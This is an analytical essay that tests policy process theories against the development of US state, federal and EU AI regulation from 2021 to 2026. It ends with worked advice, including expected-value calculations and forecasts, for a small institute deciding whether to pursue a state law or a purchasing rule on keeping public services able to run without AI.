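Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, have unusually early evidence, because they emailed 7,355 state legislators questions about AI in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Only 129 offices replied, about 2 per cent, though these came from 44 states. None were from California or Texas.

| Legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
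| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer methods | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The two parties mostly agreed that AI was risky but disagreed about how much government should do about it. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the smaller differences mean little.

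Jacobson and colleagues also studied four sets of state laws from 2019 to 2022. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial ran into trouble when its supporters talked about racial bias. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept the public's right to inspect it, and the legislature then passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which such software threatened, had pushed hard for the law.

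In 2019 Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. In 2021 some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups and passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, the companies selling the technology sent only two witnesses, and some Republicans voted for the bill.

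Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties split when a bill concerns something they already fight about, such as race, or when it uses strong regulatory tools. Advocates can avoid this by attaching AI to a less divisive subject, which they call "subsystem shopping". The idea is plausible, but the cases are all bills that passed. Jacobson and colleagues also published the study in January 2026, when they already knew that AI had become more partisan, so their account of that change is largely hindsight.

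Its suggestion that the time for cooperation was running out has since had one real test. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to pay for annual independent audits. This is a fairly strong tool, yet the vote was 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Jacobson and colleagues could point out that the bill concerned a new problem, catastrophic accidents and attacks, which neither party owned. Their four triggers can therefore explain the vote, but a forecaster could not have used them to predict which trigger would matter more.

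Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined 32 votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022 and measured how often legislators voted with their own party. Party unity rose faster on AI than on other subjects, and by 2022 it was above the average for all votes. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, but votes on bills to promote the AI industry showed no clear party pattern.

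In work published in March 2024, they expected that the usual party divisions might be forming. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* found these divisions in bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, with Republicans favouring growth and minimal rules, and Democrats favouring earlier regulation. At the federal level, Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* describes AI under the second Trump administration as a polarised battleground, though it lists five points on which the two administrations' instructions to agencies agree. The Illinois vote shows that the pattern does not hold for every kind of AI law.

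Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, set out two opposite hypotheses, that people would come to see AI mainly in terms of its ethical implications or mainly in terms of innovation and international competition. In Schiff's data from 2017 to 2019, members of Congress posted 413 tweets about AI that mentioned ethics and 417 that mentioned innovation. The Trump administration later favoured the emphasis on innovation and competition, and at a summit in Paris in 2025 Vice President Vance said the subject was now "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. But California, New York and Illinois legislated mainly about catastrophic risks, a focus that fits neither hypothesis well. Schiff had noticed this safety frame emerging but did not test it.

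### Did ChatGPT set off a punctuation?

Punctuated equilibrium theory does not predict when attention will surge, so ChatGPT's release could not refute it. With hindsight, one can infer that the theory would have predicted that the surge would produce large changes, first in venues where decisions are easy to reach and later in those where they are harder.

This matches the American record fairly well. ORF America's *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence* reports that ChatGPT spurred the Biden administration to work faster. Biden signed the executive order eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Congress, where agreement is harder, passed no comprehensive law, so the administration relied mainly on federal agencies' existing powers, as the American Action Forum's *A Look at the Biden Administration's Approach to AI Regulation* describes. Although a president can issue an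 executive order quickly, the next president can also revoke it quickly.

The European case fits less well. The Commission held its consultation in 2020 and proposed the AI Act in 2021, so ChatGPT can't have started the process, although it was released in time to influence the final text.

In American state legislatures, the number of bills grew much more than each bill's chance of passing.

| Source and period | State AI bills | Became law | Share |
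|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues, 2018 to August 2022 | 181 | 27 | 15% |
| VCU, 2019 to 2024 | Nearly 900 | 142 | About 16% |
| Curl and Rozenshtein, 2025 | Over 1,200 | Almost 150 | About 12% |

The middle row comes from a count by VCU (Virginia Commonwealth University). A forecaster who in 2022 had given every future state AI bill a 15 per cent chance of becoming law would have been close to the right rate three years later, despite the attention AI received in between. The comparison is rough because the counts define an AI bill differently. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,564 state bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, far more than VCU found in six years. About 30 per cent of the 1,804 state and federal bills in its sample mainly set up task forces, so even a large rise in AI laws need not mean a large rise in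 binding rules.

Whether attention to AI shows a sudden break depends on the measure. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tested whether the relationship between AI advances and the public's response changed in any month of 2022. For each month, it compared a model fitted to the whole surrounding period with separate models fitted to the periods before and after. November, when ChatGPT was released, ranked eleventh out of twelve, while February ranked first despite having no major milestone. When months were ranked by the size of the overall shift instead, November came first.

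The same is true of the main policies.

| Policy | Large compared with earlier AI policy there? | Binding on companies? | Still standing in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Yes | Mostly instructions to federal agencies | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its high-risk duties postponed |
| Colorado's law, 2024 | Yes | Yes, but it never took effect | No, a narrower law replaced it |
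| California, New York and Illinois laws, 2025–2026 | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes |
| White House accord, 2026 | Perhaps | No | Yes |

At least four of the five rows qualify as punctuations if a change only has to be large when it happens. If it also has to bind companies and last, Biden's order, Colorado's first law and the accord drop out. The EU AI Act is a borderline case. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. But the same amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images.

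Baumgartner and Jones's method requires a whole distribution of policy changes. AI policy is too new to provide one, so nobody can yet use the method to call any of these policies a punctuation.

### Which states copied which laws?

Colorado's 2024 law, the most ambitious state AI law of its time, required AI developers to protect consumers from discrimination. No other state appears to have enacted one as broad. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that governors vetoed or otherwise stopped several wide-ranging state bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias.

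Colorado then replaced its own version in May 2026 with a new law that requires compliance from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as an improvement that shifts attention from the technology to its results. Colorado has since suspended enforcement after a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Anyone who backed the Colorado bill in 2024 hoping that other states would copy it would have seen no copies by the end of 2026.

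The laws on *frontier* models, the most powerful ones, have spread further. California and New York enacted theirs in late 2025. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact one and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, covers the same three states in *Regulating the Frontier* (late October 2026).

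Illinois openly followed New York and California, whose laws were the model for its bill, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. New York may also have followed California, but this is less clear because its legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California's governor had signed that state's bill.

Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in all three states, and none of the three borders another. This fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that party control has become more important, but two followers are very little evidence. Democrats had full control of about 15 of the other 49 states, so two states picked at random would both be among them about 9 per cent of the time. Two states picked at random would also share no border with an earlier adopter about 78 per cent of the time, so the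 lack of shared borders is very weak evidence against an effect of proximity.

The states that did not act are more informative. Oregon borders California, while New Jersey, Connecticut and Massachusetts border New York. Democrats controlled all four, so party and proximity both suggested they would act next, but Illinois acted before any of them. Size may explain this. Of the five largest state economies, the three under Democratic control passed frontier laws, while Texas and Florida did not. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three adopting states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

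Parinandi and colleagues found a similar combination before any of these laws existed. In their event history models of state AI laws, adoption by neighbouring or ideologically similar states made no significant difference. States with larger economies and states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt, but these effects were significant only at the weak 10 per cent level. The models treat any AI law as an adoption, so a Utah programme to promote AI research counts the same as a Colorado limit on facial recognition. The agreement with the frontier laws is therefore encouraging but loose.

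The party divide is clearer in bills that copy model legislation. Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 bills with three model bills written by outside organisations, and counted a match if at least ten sentences were nearly the same. Only 25 bills matched. Twelve resembled a civil rights group's model, and the state bills among them came from Illinois, New York, Washington and Massachusetts. Four resembled a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, and came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. The other nine resembled a bill that the software company Workday reportedly promoted, and these became rarer after critical press coverage. No state in this small sample had bills matching both the civil rights and the conservative model. The method misses bills that borrow a model's ideas in new words, and it counts bills introduced rather than laws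 passed.

Pham and colleagues also repeated other scholars' expectation of a "California effect", in which Californian AI rules influence other states. They published this in January 2026, six months before Illinois acted, so the expectation counts as successful, though it was vague and gave no number or deadline. Other states may now have less need to copy the rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have already created what is essentially a national framework, because the same few developers must comply with all three laws. The number of adopting states could therefore stay low while the rules reach nearly every company they were meant for.

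### Washington against the states

In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues expected early on that the states would lead on AI policy. That has held up so far, since the states have enacted many more AI laws than Congress.

Federal politicians have tried to change this by *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget package. That month, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy* that the decision left more significant state action possible. Within six months, California and New York had enacted their frontier laws.

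In December 2025 Trump tried coercion, one of the four mechanisms of diffusion. In an executive order, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. By June 2026, ABC News reports, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, and legislators, some of them Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. A threat that the government does not carry out is a poor test of coercion, though, and the order may have deterred legislators from introducing other bills.

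One forecast from Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study is still open. At their model's rate for changes that the administration was pushing for, Congress would have about a 71 per cent chance of overriding state AI laws within two years of the December 2025 order. Congress had stalled on the issue in June, and a bipartisan draft drew strong criticism from both sides. No such law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

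The midterm elections probably lowered those odds. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026). AI decided few races, but strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026). The coalition framework's routes hypothesis allows a major change in 2027 after a shock like this, but the OpenAI incident in July was already enough for it to allow one.

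### The Brussels effect

The *Brussels effect* is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, whether because other governments copy them or because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere. When the EU was adopting the AI Act, Tallberg and colleagues recorded an expectation that it might set a global standard, as the EU's data protection law had done. They published this in February 2024, so it is a fair test, though the expectation included no date or minimum number of countries.

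The predicted Brussels effect has not occurred among the largest powers so far. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared how the United States, the EU and China write about AI. All three had adopted similar language about safety, risk and accountability, but their rules remained fundamentally different. A forecaster would have seen a Brussels effect by counting speeches, but not by counting legal duties.

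Colorado came closest among American states to the European approach with a 2024 law that set duties for high-risk systems, but it has now replaced that law. The EU has postponed its own high-risk duties, so other governments cannot yet learn from their results. The states that passed frontier laws followed one another, and their laws focus on a few large developers instead of the many uses of AI that the EU classifies by risk.

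Smaller countries may still copy the AI Act. South Korea, for example, has a law with extra duties for "high-impact" AI. The comparison of laws also leaves out companies that voluntarily apply European rules elsewhere. The effects of the EU's data protection law took years to become clear, so 2026 is early for a final verdict. But a 2024 prediction that the United States would adopt something like the AI Act within two years would have been wrong.

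### How little of this concerns structural risk

Nearly all of these policies deal with accidents, misuse or unfair decisions. The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as incidents in which a model contributes to mass casualties or damage by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). A gradual shift of work and influence from people to AI would involve no such incident, so it could happen even while auditors found every company in compliance.

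Pham and colleagues sorted the bills they studied into seven themes. The two largest were AI-generated content (including deepfakes) and task forces. The others were consumer protection, education, health, law enforcement and social media. Competition, taxation and people's dependence on AI were not among the themes, although individual bills may have dealt with them. Some of the task forces studied the effect of AI on work.

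A forecast that no government would pass a major law on structural risk would have been right almost everywhere since 2022, so these cases can't be used to tell a good theory from a bad one. The theories' partial successes come from issues with identifiable victims and a short list of companies to regulate, and may not carry over to structural risk. For example, Illinois Republicans who voted to audit a few very large developers might vote differently on a tax that affected every employer using AI.

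Connecticut has one of the few laws that touch the subject. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers there who give the legally required notice of large layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved. The rule does not stop employers from replacing workers, but it could produce some of the data that legislators and researchers lack.

Parinandi and colleagues found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment was rising, perhaps because legislators feared voters would associate AI with lost jobs. This bears directly on structural risk because, if the pattern holds, states would do less about AI just as it began to displace workers. But the data cover 2018 to 2022, when unemployment peaked in the first year of the pandemic and legislatures had other emergencies, so the link may be a coincidence. The 2026 candidates who campaigned on AI and job losses evidently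 did not consider the subject too risky to raise. The 2027 state legislative sessions will provide a better test if researchers record beforehand which states have rising unemployment and then count the AI laws those states pass.

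## What can the theories tell someone choosing whom to approach, and where?

Policy process theories can help an advocate ask good questions about a venue and avoid some common mistakes, but they can't show which venue is best. Several leading theorists have published advice for people who want to influence policy. Most of it is sensible, but hardly anyone has checked whether people who follow it win more often.

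### What theorists recommend

*Understanding and influencing the policy process* (Weible, Heikkila and colleagues, 2012) draws three strategies from existing research: learn a subsystem in depth, build networks in it, and take part for a long time. A doctor who wants a city to ban smoking in restaurants would study how the council and the health department make decisions, get to know the people there, and keep going to hearings for years. The paper describes success as "a matter of odds", which people can improve by using all three strategies consistently.

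Christopher Weible and Paul Cairney later asked specialists in eight theories for practical lessons, and introduced the results in *Practical lessons from policy theories* (2018). Policy and Politics' post of the same name, which summarises the project's first workshop, gives a longer list of recommendations. It advises advocates to find the right policymakers and venues, learn each venue's rules, form coalitions, present the problem persuasively, design politically feasible solutions, and use policy windows. This advice is based on policymakers' limited attention, since they have to ignore 99 issues for every one they decide. The post also warns against expecting major change just because a different party has won an election, which is worth remembering before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

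*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2018) builds on Kingdon's account of policy windows. A policy entrepreneur is someone who invests time and skill in promoting a proposal. Cairney says successful ones tell a good story about a problem, have a solution ready before anyone is paying attention, and adapt to the size of the venue. In a system as large as the American federal government, they have to wait for an opportunity. In a small country or a state government, they can sometimes create one by bringing together a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, though only "under particular conditions". If so, an organisation with two staff has a reason to prefer a small venue.

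Cairney and Oliver (2018), in *How should academics engage in policymaking to achieve impact?*, are less encouraging. They point out that many venues have unwritten rules that outsiders can learn only through intensive study, and that a person may be an insider in one venue and excluded from another. Policy research recommends investing for the long term, they write, but offers "no assurances" of success. Few policy entrepreneurs succeed, and those who do owe more to their circumstances than to their skill. Cairney and Oliver ask whether it is reasonable to expect researchers to spend a whole career waiting for a window of opportunity that may never open.

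### Does following the advice help?

For *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy*, Oliver and Cairney searched in the summer of 2018 for publications that tell researchers how to influence policy. They found 86, mostly blog posts, letters and editorials, and 34 of them were less than about two years old. Publications in subjects as different as ecology and economics gave much the same advice, such as to do good research, write clearly, understand the policy process and build relationships.

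This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Oliver and Cairney report that the writers often cited one another, sometimes in identical words, and assumed that their advice worked without demonstrating it. Few researchers had evaluated strategies for getting evidence into policy, and those evaluations tended not to offer advice to individuals. The writers also disagreed about whether researchers should recommend a policy or explain the options and stay neutral. Nobody seems to have compared how often the two approaches succeed in the same venue.

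UPEN, a British network of universities that work with policymakers, adds that most such advice comes from prominent researchers reflecting on their own experience. These researchers already had good access and support, so a junior researcher who copied them might get a very different reception. People who did the same things without success don't get invited to write about it.

In *Purposes and paths in drawing practical lessons from policy theories* (2022), Weible and Cairney, themselves policy theorists, write that scholars "often assume, rather than demonstrate" that research on the policy process produces cumulative knowledge. They propose that each group of specialists explain its findings clearly to everyone else, and reconsider the state of the field if that fails. This would expose theories that nobody can explain, but it would not show whether the clear ones predict anything.

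In the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues, a group that had seen no change after two years had about a 15 per cent chance of seeing some in the next two, and it might not have been the change the group wanted. This suggests that two more years of work usually bring no change. The figures don't show what persistence achieved, because the researchers did not compare groups that stayed with groups that gave up.

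A proper test would be hard to run. Suppose building a coalition raises a campaign's chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 700 campaigns that built coalitions and as many that didn't. They would also have to make sure the two groups were otherwise alike.

### Advice that cannot fail

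No result can count against the advice to build coalitions and be patient. If an advocate follows it and the law doesn't pass, one can always say the advocate should have found better allies or waited longer. A record of successes among people who followed the advice is therefore weak evidence that it works.

A more specific version could be proved wrong. An example is the claim that groups with five years' experience of a subject get their bills to a committee vote twice as often as groups in their first two years. Anyone with a list of groups and bills could check that, but they would need to follow the groups from the start. Groups that keep losing may close before their fifth year, which would make experience look more useful than it is.

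The advice on coalitions is vague in another way. Wesche and Hekkert (2025) reviewed research on advocacy coalitions for what it offers researchers studying the shift to sustainable technologies. They write that that field stresses the importance of coordination, but that the processes behind it remain "insufficiently understood". An advocate who decides to form a coalition still doesn't know whether the members should share staff, agree on one bill or just avoid criticising each other in public.

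Some theorists say they never meant to provide instructions. Weible and Ingold (2018), in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, write that "the best we can do is to offer ways of thinking" and trust people to judge their own situation. Taffoni, in a 2022 review of Weible and Cairney's book, likewise praises treating theories as lenses. Cairney (2021), in *The Politics of Policy Design*, suggests using the theories as cautionary tales about how little control anyone has, and thinks drawing lessons from them to maximise one's influence "raises more problems than it solves".

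This is a fair defence of the advice as a checklist. Some advocates do just publish a report and wait for officials to read it, and a checklist that prevents this is worth having. The advice also has some content, because a sensible person could believe the opposite, for example that short, loud campaigns work better than long, quiet ones. But Weible, Heikkila and colleagues, like the workshop post, also claim that their strategies improve the odds. Supporting that claim requires comparing people who used the strategies with people who didn't.

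### Which statements are safe to use?

The table sorts some of the theorists' claims, and some findings from research on policy change, by the kind of evidence for them. "Counted data" means researchers counted failures as well as successes. "Case studies" means the evidence comes from histories of particular policies, most of them chosen because the policy had changed.

| Statement | Evidence | Basis |
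|---|---|---|
| Policy usually stays the same for at least two years | Counted data | 98 randomly chosen lobbying issues |
| AI bills pass more often in state legislatures than in Congress | Counted data | About 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent |
| States tend to copy states that the same party controls | Counted data | 602 state policies |
| Disasters do not generally lead to reform | Counted data | Disaster policy in 85 countries |
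| A proposal should be ready before attention arrives | Case studies | Histories of reforms |
| Advocates who lose in one venue should try another | Case studies | American pesticide policy, among others |
| A policy can create its own supporters | Case studies | German energy policy |
| AI bills do better when tied to a less divisive subject | Case studies | Four sets of state laws, all of which passed |
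| Coalitions and patience improve the odds by a useful amount | Unsupported | No comparison with groups that did otherwise |
| A window for AI policy is open now | Unsupported | No closing date and no probability |
| Institutional friction shows which state will act next | Unsupported | No significant effect in a comparison of 50 states |

Advocates can still draw the wrong conclusions about causes from counted data. State legislatures pass a larger share of their AI bills than Congress does, partly because many state bills only set up a task force. A demanding bill moved from Congress to a state would therefore not necessarily have a 12 per cent chance of passing. The figure is still a useful starting point, which advocates can adjust for what they know about their own bill.

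An unsupported claim may still be true. Patience probably helps in some subsystems, and it would be foolish to avoid allies just because nobody has run a trial. But a funder shouldn't spend much more money because of an unsupported claim. Extending a grant from three years to six, for instance, needs a better reason than the general advice to be patient.

### What to ask about a venue

Suppose the small foundation gives its grant to an institute that wants public bodies to remain able to run essential services without AI. Hospitals, benefit offices and emergency call centres would have to keep enough trained staff and simple equipment to do this, and practise doing it. This would reduce one kind of structural risk, because a government that can't run its services without AI can't easily refuse its suppliers' demands.

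The institute is considering two venues. The state legislature could pass a law that imposes the duty on all public bodies. The state's purchasing department could write a similar duty into its rules for buying AI systems.

It should first find out who has the authority to decide, because a venue that can't impose the duty isn't worth approaching, however friendly its staff are. In the legislature, a committee chair may control whether the bill gets a hearing, and then both chambers and the governor have to agree. In the purchasing department, one senior official may be able to sign the rule, but it would cover only the bodies that buy through the department, and perhaps only new contracts.

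Many of the people to approach already work in government. Baumgartner (2008) reports that the lobbying study identified 2,221 important players, of whom 40 per cent were government officials, an average of about nine officials and 14 outside lobbyists per issue. An institute that listed only companies and campaign groups would therefore miss a large share of the important players. It may also need to learn the venue's unwritten rules, and the easiest way may be to hire somebody who has worked there.

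Finding out who can block the proposal is harder, because opponents may not have shown themselves. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that people who defend the status quo engage in far fewer activities than those who challenge it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in its review of the resulting book that defenders often don't need to mobilise at all. So the proposal may have opponents even if nobody has spoken against it. Suppliers of AI systems might expect the duty to raise their prices. The budget office may have promised savings from cutting staff, and some agencies may already have let those staff go. Before publishing a bill, the institute could ask each of them privately whether it objects.

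It also needs to know who is already organised. Weible and Ingold suggest looking for people in relevant government positions, people outside government who speak at hearings or comment on rules, and people with a reputation for informal influence. They also recommend looking for those who are not yet active but would gain or lose from the decision. For the institute, these might include public-sector unions, emergency planners and groups that help people claim benefits.

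Weible and Ingold assume that coalitions form mainly in response to threats, including a rival's proposals. If they are right, the institute's bill could cause an opposing coalition to form. A technical change to purchasing rules might alarm fewer people than a bill announced at a press conference, though it would probably attract fewer supporters.

### Preparing early and expecting to lose

Cairney argues for preparing early because a workable policy can take years or decades to develop, and politicians lose interest long before that. Development is slow partly because other people have to get used to the policy and suggest changes. Cairney compares a policy window to a space launch, which the controllers will abort unless everything is right at the same time. For the institute, preparing early would mean drafting both the law and the purchasing rule, estimating their costs, and collecting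 objections before an AI failure puts the subject in the news.

The evidence for this comes from case studies and has a built-in bias. Every law that passes must have a text, so histories of successful reforms will always include a finished proposal. They don't show how many finished proposals nobody ever used. Legislators can also sometimes draft quickly, or at least appear to, as House members did with their shutdown bill after the Hugging Face incident.

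The best argument for preparing early is that it takes little work. Two people could produce a decent draft in a few months and adapt it to either venue.

Even a well-prepared proposal with powerful supporters will often fail. *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on telephone services. Telecommunications companies hated the tax, and a junior member of Congress agreed to lead a popular bill that might save consumers millions of dollars, but it didn't pass. Marie Hojnacki, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard in *K Street and the Status Quo* that every new administration underestimates how hard it is to change the status quo.

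If each of three independent attempts has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. In practice the chance is usually lower, because attempts are rarely independent and a budget crisis or a hostile governor could defeat all three. The institute should therefore plan for losing and prefer attempts that leave something useful behind when they fail. A survey of which public services can no longer run without AI would be valuable to other people even if no legislator sponsored the bill.

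### What the theories cannot supply

None of the theories will tell the institute whether to expect a change by 2029, when the grant ends, or in 2035.

The theories don't predict which side will win either. Even a full list of each side's resources would help only a little, because Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources barely predicted success.

Even afterwards, the institute may not know what effect its work had. Cairney and Oliver write that it is often impossible to tell what one person contributed in a complex policymaking environment. British universities can nonetheless gain funding by showing that their research influenced policy, and Cairney and Oliver complain that this has encouraged heroic stories about individual academics. The institute will face a similar temptation to claim credit when it reports to the foundation.

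The theories also can't prove that a method that worked on one issue will work on another. People who want governments to use more evidence often treat tobacco control as a model. Cairney describes how its campaigners combined research on the harm from smoking with emotional appeals about children, estimated the economic costs, presented clean air as a right that outweighed the right to smoke, and called smoking an epidemic. The institute could try each of these methods, but the tobacco campaign doesn't indicate how likely they are to succeed, because smoking had a measurable death toll and a recognisable industry, and a slow loss of the ability to work without AI has neither.

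### An example with numbers

The institute could compare its two venues by multiplying the chance of success in each by the value of succeeding there. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | State law | Purchasing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within three years | 5 to 20% | 10 to 30% |
| Value if it succeeds | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected value | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The rule is worth half as much as the law because it covers fewer bodies and a later official could withdraw it more easily. The chances should represent how much the institute adds. If a law had a 4 per cent chance without the institute's help and a 10 per cent chance with it, the institute should count only the extra 6 points. For a duty that nobody else is proposing, the chance without the institute is close to zero, so the amount it adds is nearly the same as the full chance.

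The expected values of the law and the rule overlap, so they don't settle the choice. The law would be clearly better only if its chance of passing were above 15 per cent, because its expected value would then exceed the highest figure for the rule. No policy process theory can tell a bill with a 10 per cent chance from one with a 16 per cent chance. The base rate for state AI bills doesn't help much either, since it falls inside the range the institute started with. Party alignment might add to the law's value if the same party governs other states that could copy it, but only if the law passes.

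The choice also depends on how much the rule is worth relative to the law, which the theories don't address. If the rule is worth half as much as the law, then at the midpoints of the ranges the law has an expected value of 0.125 and the rule 0.10. If the institute decided that the rule was worth 0.7 as much, the rule's expected value would rise to 0.14 and exceed the law's.

The amount of work each option takes may be a better guide. Suppose the law would occupy both employees for all three years, or six years of work, while the rule would take two years of work. The law then has an expected value of 0.008 to 0.033 per year of work, and the rule 0.025 to 0.075. The ranges still overlap slightly, but choosing the rule would leave four years of work for something else.

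A law is usually harder to undo than an administrative rule, though Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. The institute may also find it easier to change course if it starts with the purchasing rule. If it gets nowhere after a year, it can take what it has learned to the legislature. After a public fight over a bill, agencies that opposed it may be less willing to help with a rule.

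The institute could also test how willing officials are by asking one agency to operate a service for a day without AI. Suppose officials are equally likely to be willing or reluctant, and the rule has a 30 per cent chance if they are willing and a 10 per cent chance if they are reluctant. Suppose also that the trial takes six months, and that this delay lowers the law's chance from 12.5 to 11 per cent. If officials are willing, the institute pursues the rule, with an expected value of 0.15. If they are reluctant, it pursues the law, with an expected value of 0.11. The average is 0.13, only slightly more than the 0.125 from choosing the law at once.

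So better knowledge of the odds would not justify the trial by itself. But the trial would also show what the duty would cost and which tasks staff have forgotten how to do, and the institute could use that evidence in both venues. With these numbers, starting with the purchasing department and a one-day trial looks reasonable, mostly because it costs little and leaves the institute able to change course. The institute could have identified both reasons without policy theory.

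### A procedure for using the theories

The institute should begin by defining success. Otherwise, once it has a result to defend, it could call almost any outcome progress. Success might mean, for example, a binding duty that covers hospitals, benefit payments and emergency calls and requires a test every year. The duty would have to be adopted by the end of 2029 and be in force twelve months later. A task force to study the subject would not count.

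Next it should write down a base rate and a forecast, and explain any difference between them. If about 14 per cent of state AI bills become law, the institute might give its own bill an 8 per cent chance because the duty costs money and most bills that pass don't. Theories can help by suggesting reasons to adjust a forecast, such as a sponsor from the governing party or an agency that has already objected. The institute should record how much each reason changed the forecast. It could also ask an outside forecaster or a language model for a separate estimate, preferably before showing them its own.

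The institute can learn almost nothing from a single forecast of the final result. If it forecasts a 12 per cent chance of success, its Brier score will be about 0.01 if it fails and about 0.77 if it succeeds. Neither score shows whether 12 per cent was a good estimate. The institute should therefore also forecast some earlier steps, and decide in advance what it will do if they don't happen. The entries below are again illustrative.

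| Event and deadline | Forecast | Plan if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| An agency agrees to a one-day trial by June 2027 | 50% | Ask two more agencies, then stop work on the rule in December |
| The purchasing department publishes a draft rule by June 2028 | 25% | Move both staff to the legislature |
| A member of the governing party sponsors the bill by January 2029 | 40% | Publish the survey of services and offer the draft to groups in other states |
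| A duty that meets the definition is adopted by December 2029 | 12% | Return any unspent money and publish the record |

The third column gives stopping points because the theorists recommend patience, and without a stopping point that advice can never be shown wrong. Someone who has worked on a rule for eighteen months can always think of a reason to give it six more. With a written stopping point, the staff would at least have to explain what has changed since they chose it. The institute should also be willing to change the plan in response to good news. If three agencies volunteered for the trial in the first month, it might reasonably raise its forecast for the rule and postpone the bill.

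When each deadline passes, somebody outside the institute should decide whether the event happened, because the staff will be tempted to count a partial success. The institute can then compare its Brier score with the score from using base rates alone, where base rates exist. Four forecasts are far too few to judge a theory, but a funder that asked thirty grantees to do the same would have 120 after three years. If the grantees had also recorded which theory or piece of advice changed each forecast, the funder could start to see which ones improved the forecasts.
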